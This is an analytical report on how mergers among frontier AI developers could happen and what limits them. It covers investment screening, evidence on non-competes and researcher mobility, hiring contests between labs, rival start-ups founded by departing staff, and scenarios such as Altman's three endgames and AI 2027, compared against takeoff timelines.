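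The American outbound figures have the same weakness. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports some 100 notifications of investments in Chinese chips and AI in about 21 months. Banned investments leave no record if investors decide against them or make them without telling anyone. The Treasury may not catch many of the unreported ones. In January 2026 Skadden noted that the Treasury had asked for less than $10 million to run the programme, although Congress had authorised up to $150 million.

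Some deals fail before any formal review begins. In January 2021 the Canadian retailer Couche-Tard dropped a €16 billion takeover approach to the French supermarket chain Carrefour within days, after France's finance minister publicly opposed it. AI developers also turn down some investors on their own initiative. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for a block of its shares, citing national security. A fund belonging to Mubadala, a Gulf investor from Abu Dhabi, bought a large part of that block.

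The Manus decision may most affect companies that have not yet been founded. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese technology founders. Some may give up on selling to an American company, and others may leave China before they have built anything that officials could call Chinese technology. If they leave, the United States or Singapore would gain a start-up without a deal that screeners could block.

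## Studies of researchers who change employers or found rivals

A merger can give one company control of two developers' chips and model weights, but their researchers can still leave. Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024 brought Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the start-up, back to Google. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. If enough researchers left after a merger, the combined developer would lose much of what it had paid for, and some of them might start a new rival.

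Most research on how easily skilled staff can leave is about non-competes, contract terms that bar employees from joining or founding a rival for a set time after they leave.

### Evidence from changes in the law

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century. In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this helped Silicon Valley succeed by letting engineers change jobs freely. Comparing states can't prove his argument, because California also has unusual universities, investors and culture. In 2006 the economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed jobs more often than those elsewhere. But Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, points out that they found no such difference in California's other industries, where non-competes are also unenforceable.

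Michigan is a better test because it changed its law by accident. When its legislature reformed the state's antitrust laws in March 1985, it repealed a 1905 ban on non-competes, apparently without noticing. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. It counted a job change whenever an inventor's successive patents belonged to different employers. It compared the trend in job changes in Michigan with the trend in the other states, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all of them equally.

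Job changes among Michigan's inventors rose more slowly than in the other states. The 2008 paper puts this relative drop in mobility at 19.8% outside the car industry, while *Non-compete Agreements*, a later review by Marx and Fleming, gives 8.1%. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow technical specialisms. Patents are an imperfect record of job changes because they miss jobs that an inventor held between two patents and don't show whether someone resigned or was fired.

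Hawaii banned non-competes in July 2015, but only in new contracts at technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared the state's technology workers with workers in its other industries and with technology workers in other states. The ban raised mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. These results cover one small state for less than two years, and the measure of mobility counts dismissals as well as resignations. Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) notes that Hawaii also banned clauses against recruiting former co-workers, so some of the effect may come from people taking colleagues with them, which is common in AI.

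The only randomised evidence comes from freelance recruiters, whose job is very different from a researcher's. Cowgill and Freiberg varied the terms of about 14,000 offers of short contracts to these recruiters at two finance firms. Removing the non-compete increased moves between the competing firms by 30 to 57%, with no sign that confidential information leaked.

Researchers disagree more about whether non-competes prevent new companies. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, looked at law changes across many states. Where enforcement became stricter, companies spent more on research, but inventors moved less, fewer new businesses started and the number of patents fell. Kang and Fleming, in *Non‐competes, business dynamism, and concentration*, found that after Florida made enforcement easier in 1996, large firms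 expanded there while entrepreneurs and small firms became less likely to enter. Carlino, however, found that Michigan's change had no effect on the rate at which new businesses started. His main data cover every kind of business, including shops and restaurants, so they could hide a fall in the small number started by people leaving technology companies. Among high-tech businesses alone, he found some increase, but only with one of his four comparison groups.

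Younge, Tong and Fleming found in *How Anticipated Employee Mobility Affects Acquisition Likelihood* that limits on employees' mobility make a company more likely to become an acquisition target, especially if it employs many knowledge workers. Buyers want to be confident that employees will stay. They can be much less confident of that in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, because the state bans noncompete agreements. The ban probably discourages some AI mergers before anyone proposes them.

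### From ordinary inventors to a few hundred AI researchers

Average effects of this size would make little difference to a frontier developer. Suppose it has 300 important researchers and 15% of them, or 45 people, leave each year. On the two Michigan estimates, non-competes would keep between four and nine of those 45. Whether those few included the person who ran its largest training runs would matter far more than how many stayed.

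Leading AI researchers are much richer than most inventors, so they can afford to wait out a non-compete. Marx and Fleming give the example of Vic Gundotra, a Microsoft executive who spent a year out of work before joining Google. Researchers can also move to places that ban non-competes. After Michigan lifted its ban, its most productive inventors were especially likely to move to states that still had one.

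For less famous staff, a non-compete can be very effective without reaching a court. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, an older branch of AI. A quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the field, although none of them had been sued.

The effects of ordinary takeovers may be a better guide to a merger than those of non-competes. About a third of the employees that American technology companies gain by acquiring start-ups leave within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires, and the problem is worse among high earners. One likely reason is that acquired employees chose to join the start-up, not the buyer.

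The contest model from the economics of mergers gives a rough estimate of how much departures could reduce the gain from a merger. If two of four equal developers merge and pooling cuts the cost of progress by 20%, their joint expected payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.184 of the prize. If the merger also drives away an extra fifth of one partner's researchers, or a tenth of the combined staff, and the cost of progress rises in proportion, the saving shrinks to about 11% and the payoff to 0.148. The departures therefore eliminate about three fifths of the gain. The loss would be larger if the calculation included what the departing researchers contribute to rival developers.

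### What a developer can do to hold its staff

California now treats non-competes as void even if the employee signed them in another state. However, people who sell their whole stake in a business can agree not to compete with the buyer. A developer that bought another could therefore bind the founders to a non-compete, at least if they sold all their shares, but probably not researchers with small holdings.

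The FTC issued a rule banning almost all non-competes in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. State laws continue to diverge. Florida began allowing non-competes of up to four years in July 2025, according to *Florida Becomes Most Employer-Friendly State for Non-Competes*. Morrison Foerster expects the Florida law to conflict with California's rules when someone moves between the two states (*Florida Doubles Down on Non-Competes as Florida CHOICE Act Becomes Law*). The Florida law has little effect on the leading AI developers for now because none of them has its headquarters there.

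Courts in England enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff and paid them while they waited. A year's paid leave costs Google far less than a training run, and by the end much of what the researcher knew is out of date. The British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes in November 2025.

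A developer can also sue over stolen trade secrets, wherever it is based, but theft is much harder to prove than a change of employer. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain secrets about Grok. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not describe any wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI file a new version. Apple has a similar case against OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Such suits rarely keep anyone from leaving, though they may make a rival more careful about whom it hires and what it asks new employees.

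Employers in California usually retain researchers by paying them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and more shares than its competitors did. Shares that an employee receives only after several years work much like a non-compete, because an employee who leaves early gives them up. But a richer rival can compensate the employee for the loss.

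### Who leaves, and where they go

The retention figures below show how many of the people each company had hired over the previous two years were still there. They come from the investment firm SignalFire, and Fortune (2025) reported them. The other figures, which Nolan reports, come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

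| Developer | Recent hires still there, 2025 | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not reported |

The ratio of arrivals to departures favors young companies. A developer with 100 researchers that hires 110 and loses five has a ratio of 22. One with 1,000 that hires 100 and loses 50 has a ratio of 2, though both lost 5% of their researchers. Some of Anthropic's apparent advantage over Google DeepMind therefore only reflects faster growth. But Google DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the spring of 2023, when it merged with Brain, so its position has clearly worsened.

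Google has lost some very senior people. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026. Jeff Dean, whom Google had made chief scientist in the 2023 merger, left in August with three colleagues to found a start-up. Staff told Nolan they were leaving because of rivals' offers, falling morale and the shift from open-ended research to products.

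Google DeepMind's pool of specialists in language models or multimodal systems was still growing, although Nolan also describes a net loss of expertise in language models. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but two people joined for each one who left. For every 100 departures, the company would therefore have lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31. It may, however, have been replacing experienced people with newer ones.

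SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For moves between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The OpenAI figure points to a risk in merging OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders and many of its later recruits left OpenAI by choice. If OpenAI's managers ran the combined company, many of these people would again be working for an organisation they had chosen to leave.

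### Meta's offers and how long its recruits stayed

Top pay for AI specialists had reached about $500,000 by 2017 and more than $700,000 around 2023. Meta offered far more in the summer of 2025. Altman said that it had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The largest reported offer, to Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab, could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch declined at first but joined Meta that autumn.

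Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven AI laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Twenty-four of the moves were to Meta, 13 of them in June 2025. Meta's hires included all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office. The list relies on press reports, so it leaves out most ordinary job changes.

Axios reports that several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Two went to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple for a reported $200 million or more, also reportedly joined OpenAI within a year. Meta has not published how many of the others remain, so outsiders cannot calculate the group's retention rate. In 2026 the reported moves favoured OpenAI and Anthropic.

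Meta remains a frontier developer, but its hiring did not put it in the lead. Researchers told Axios that, besides pay, they care about access to computing power, influence over what their company builds and freedom to choose their methods. A company that is behind has to pay extra to make up for offering less of these. The leaders can offer shares that staff expect to rise in value, which costs the leaders less and is harder for a rival to match. Money therefore seems more useful for keeping a trailing developer competitive than for gathering all the researchers at one company.

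### Developers founded by people who left others

Anthropic is the clearest case of departing researchers founding a frontier rival, since its models were among the best available within about four years of its founders leaving OpenAI. xAI, which Musk founded with people from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and other established laboratories, also reached the frontier. Mistral, whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta, has not caught up with the leaders, and none of the newer companies below is known to have done so.

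Several of the sums come from Aesop Academy's (2026) summary of a CNBC report, and the Discovery Loop sum comes from Dean's *Our Seed Round* (2026).

| Company | Where the founders came from | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, among others | $3 billion by April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion in 2025 |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2 billion in October 2025 |
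| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Meta | $1 billion |
| Humans& | Anthropic and xAI, among others | $480 million |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Google and Anthropic | $335 million |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | $300 million |

These sums are very large for new companies, several of which had nothing to sell when they raised the money. They total about $11.4 billion, which would cover less than four months of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX for computing power at the full rate.

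Thinking Machines Lab shows how far a strong team can get with $2 billion. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The company admits that Inkling is not the best model available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026). Four of its co-founders left within a year, but in September it was still in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, 2026). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put its valuation at $40 billion or more.

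Some of these companies specialize rather than trying to build the best general model. Periodic Labs works on scientific discovery and Ricursive Intelligence on chip design. AMI Labs is pursuing an alternative to language models. If one of these approaches turned out to be much better, its developer might overtake the leaders without matching their spending, and a merger of today's leaders would not prevent that.

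Anthropic and xAI both had backers who could pay for chips on the same scale as the leading developers, which may be the main difference between them and other new rivals. Relying on such backers also limits how independent a new rival can be. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, whose founders had just left Google, so it will profit if the startup succeeds and may get the first chance to buy it if the money runs out.

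### Whether free movement spreads talent or gathers it

Researchers who leave a company take knowledge with them, even when they take no documents. They know which experiments failed and roughly how their old employer trained its models, which saves a competitor months of work. Marx and Fleming cite evidence that knowledge spreads more slowly where non-competes are enforceable. California generally doesn't enforce them, so a developer there can't expect to keep a better technique to itself for long, and one company is less able to gain a large lead.

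Mergers may even lead to more new rivals. Marx and Fleming describe work by Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson on biotechnology, where takeovers and stock-market listings give senior staff the money and opportunity to start their own companies. Fewer of them did so in places that enforced non-competes. If AI follows the same pattern, Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should lead to a number of new companies in California over the next few years, as would a merger that paid staff in cash or in shares they could sell.

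Bidding wars can concentrate talent, since a developer with a rising share price can hire people who will help it rise further. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60% of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, the combined company would find it easier to keep unhappy researchers, because they would have one fewer strong competitor to join.

So far, researchers' freedom to change employers has mostly worked against a single dominant developer. Google DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Google once employed an unusually large share of the world's leading AI researchers, and many of them now work for its competitors. But the result is a few strong developers and many small ones, because researchers can move much more easily than computing power can.

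### If AI does most of the research

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the research. Axios reports that some AI researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of improving models, and are trying to earn as much as they can before that happens.

If they are right, mergers would become less vulnerable to researchers leaving. If people account for 60% of a combined developer's research output and AI systems for the rest, losing a third of the people reduces output by a fifth. If people account for only 10%, the same departures reduce it by about 3%. This assumes that human and AI contributions add up independently. For a while the opposite could be true, because a few people might each direct thousands of AI agents, and losing one of those people would then do more damage than losing a researcher does today.

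Leavers would also find it harder to compete. They would need a lot of computing power and a model good enough to do research. A developer can keep its best models for its own use or refuse to sell access to a competitor, as Anthropic did when it expected OpenAI to buy Windsurf. But a new company would no longer need hundreds of researchers. Discovery Loop has 43 people and, according to Dean, already runs experiments on a similar scale to much larger organisations. With enough chips and a strong model that anyone could download, a team of that size might be a serious rival.

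Staff would have less power to stop a merger they opposed if AI systems did nearly all of the developer's research, because the developer could let most of them go and complete the merger anyway. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, the threat worked because the company could not have carried on without them.

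## Scenarios and forecasts in which developers are combined

In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including merging the largest AI laboratories, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Forecasters and researchers have also described ways in which companies or governments might combine AI projects. Their work is evidence of what informed people consider possible, but none of them appears to have estimated the probability that leading developers will merge.

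### Altman's three endgames

Under the first proposal, an international body would enforce safety standards on all developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under the second, the largest laboratories would merge, or would channel their work through one entity that supplied new models to participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan" because DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had suggested something similar about ten years earlier, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries share. Under the third, the first developer whose AI could improve itself would use its new wealth to cut everyone else off from computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on). Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

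Altman rejected the third proposal, telling staff, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Two people who knew what he had said thought he leaned towards the international body, according to Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese summary of the report. Long adds that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which proposal to push for. Altman also said that the first two proposals would need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not give ground to competitors for now.

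These second-hand accounts of a private meeting are good evidence that the head of a leading developer thinks a merger of laboratories is worth discussing with staff, but weak evidence that one will happen. Altman reportedly preferred the proposal that would leave OpenAI independent.

The third proposal is mainly a case of outpacing, since the winner gets ahead through its own research. It could still end in combination, because a company that rich could buy its rivals or take over their chip contracts. The proposal's name is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who wrote in a 2022 essay that he was not recommending burning all GPUs. He used it to illustrate how drastic a step might be needed to stop others from building dangerous AI.

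### Merging by agreement

Nick Bostrom considered something like the Demis plan in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, long before Altman's talk. He wrote that competing AI teams could pool their efforts, companies could merge or invest in one another, and states could join an international project. Developers that worked together would have less reason to hurry and more time for safety, which is also the argument of the race model he helped devise. Cooperation could also reduce the risk of conflict and spread the benefits more widely. But Bostrom thought such a project would need much tighter security than CERN and might even have to isolate its scientists from the outside world.

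This assumes that the partners could trust one another not to run a secret project, and that the leader would want partners. Bostrom argued that if AI went from human level to superintelligence very quickly, the first project would probably finish before any other had started, and could then gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. A developer that expected to be first would have little reason to share that position. Agreement should be easiest while nobody knows who will win, as seems to be the case among the leading American developers in 2026, but it can still fail if each of them is confident of winning.

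OpenAI had raised a version of this idea in May 2023, when Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would become part of. In January 2026 the research group Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series*, on whether governments should develop AGI together and what the best workable joint project would look like. Forethought presented most of the series as work in progress that its authors did not plan to continue.

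The strongest objection to the Demis plan is that it would deliberately create a single dominant developer. The participating governments could limit the developer's power in its founding agreement and require it to let many companies sell services built on its models. Forethought considered such safeguards for a single Western project and found them less robust than competition. If customers had no rival to switch to, the managers of a sole project could drop a safeguard and stay in business.

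### Combination by government order

A government could also combine developers without their consent. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By July 2027 the other American companies realise they are losing and lobby for regulations to slow OpenBrain down.

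The next month, the White House prepares a plan in case China threatens America's lead. The government would use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and leave other American companies with about 20%. DeepCent, China's leading developer, has 10%.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the more hopeful one, the United States combines its leading projects, and outside researchers join the safety work. This makes AI safer, but according to the scenario's summary, the resulting superintelligence serves a committee of company leaders and government officials, who then have power over humanity's future. Things turn out well largely because the committee chooses to use that power well.

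China combines its developers earlier in the scenario. Its government begins nationalising AI research in mid-2026 and takes about a year to bring the best researchers into one group led by DeepCent. In reality, Alibaba and Moonshot were still releasing competing models in the autumn of 2026.

The American plan depends on having an obvious leader to receive the chips, but the scenario's publisher, AI Futures, later doubted that there would be one. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and its new scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. If a government had to choose among three such companies, it might well back the wrong one.

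The plan would also stretch the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress let a separate power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Handing one company's data centres to a competitor would be a new use of the Act, and the owners would probably sue. Even so, in February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of Claude and raised the possibility of compelling the company under the Act (ExoBrain, 2026).

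Even a lawful order might not achieve its purpose. Pooling chips should speed up American research, but Forethought points out that China might respond by centralising too, and that one large project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several. Forethought also thinks a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but more tempting to thieves. Its view that centralising would probably be bad depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is under 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who put the risk at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race.

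### Several developers under common rules

OpenAI's public position in November 2026 was closer to Altman's first endgame. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". It also considered a national perspective, in which countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems themselves. A government that took the national view might still prefer one strong American developer to several.

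Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's statement did not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or propose a penalty for breaking the rules. These omissions are the proposal's most serious weakness, because a developer that secretly passed a limit could gain a large lead over those that stopped. OpenAI also has an interest in praising competition, since it would lose its independence under most of the alternatives.

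Forethought suggests rules that would limit the leader's advantage more directly. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. Because this second rule sets a ratio rather than a number of months, it would still limit the leader's advantage if progress became very fast. The rule would work only if someone could check what the leader had trained and rivals had enough chips to run what they bought.

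If AGI earns enough to support several developers, Forethought doubts that rising costs will force them to merge. But investors may have to pay for training years before that revenue arrives.

### Deal time and takeoff time

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027*, it lasts about nine months, from March 2027, when an AI can first do the best human programmer's job, to December, when AI reaches superintelligence. The forecasters thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. Applying that range to the nine months gives a fast takeoff of about 55 days and a slow one of about 45 months.

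The table compares these lengths with the time different forms of combination take, assuming the companies start combining on the first day of the takeoff.

| Form of combination | Time needed | Fast takeoff, 55 days | *AI 2027*, 9 months | Slow takeoff, 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing model weights | Hours to copy, perhaps days to get running | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Licence-and-hire deal, like Microsoft's with Inflection | Under 3 weeks from letter of intent to announcement | Fits | Fits | Fits |
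| Purchase with a short review, like SpaceX's of Cursor | 59 days from signing to closing | Slightly too long | Fits | Fits |
| Merger with no review, up to the first joint model, like Google's | Just under 8 months | Too long | Barely fits | Fits |
| Full US merger review | About a year | Too long | Too long | Fits |
| Full review, then a first joint model | About 20 months | Too long | Too long | Fits |

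The estimate for copying weights comes from the scenario, in which Chinese spies steal a model of about three terabytes in under two hours. At one gigabyte per second, an authorised copy would take 50 minutes. The receiving developer would then have to make the model run well on its own chips, which could take longer if the two companies used different kinds of chip.

In practice, nobody is likely to start combining developers on the first day. The White House in the scenario makes its plan in August, when only four months remain. If events moved five times as fast, those four months would be about 24 days, and a licence-and-hire deal would leave the new staff less than about a week to contribute. If events moved at a fifth of the speed, the four months would be 20, barely enough for a full review and a first joint model. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or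 days, so there might be time to copy weights but not to negotiate over who should get them.

Delay also matters more when research is moving quickly. By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress on its training methods every week. At that rate, it would make more than eight years' worth of progress during a purchase that took 59 days to close. The smaller partner's models and techniques would be badly out of date by then, and its researchers might have little to add because AI would already be doing most of the research.

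A trailing company's chips would still be valuable to OpenBrain, which at that stage is held back mainly by a shortage of computing power for experiments. The trailing companies' data centres would give it two and a half times as much. OpenBrain could rent the chips, as Anthropic already rents chips from SpaceX, and send its own model to run on them, without owning the companies or moving any equipment. The main drawback would be weaker security, because the model's weights would then be in more places where someone could steal them.

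A fast takeoff therefore makes an ordinary merger less useful and emergency pooling of chips and weights more useful, but emergency pooling has legal delays too. Two leading rivals could not pool their research before regulators had cleared a merger, and a contract to pool it might break competition law. The Defense Production Act offers protection to voluntary agreements, but in the pandemic the agreement on medical supplies took effect only on 17 August 2020, 157 days after the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March. Compulsory orders were quicker. Two weeks after the declaration, President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, though telling a company to fill an order is far less drastic than making it work for a competitor.

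Developers could save time by preparing early. US clearance for a merger normally lasts a year after the waiting period ends, so two companies could get through the review and then close the deal when they needed to within that year. This would work better for a leading developer and a small company with useful chips than for two leading developers, whose merger the government would probably challenge. A developer that had made an assist pledge could also agree on terms with likely partners beforehand, including which chips it would lend and who would control the weights.

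In a slow takeoff, companies would have time for almost any kind of deal, but regulators, rivals and unhappy researchers would also have time to respond. The takeoff would last roughly four years, and Anthropic's models were among the best available about four years after its founders left OpenAI.

Emergency pooling would give companies much less chance to change their minds. Those that lent their chips might get them back after two months, but by then the borrower could be the only one with superintelligence.
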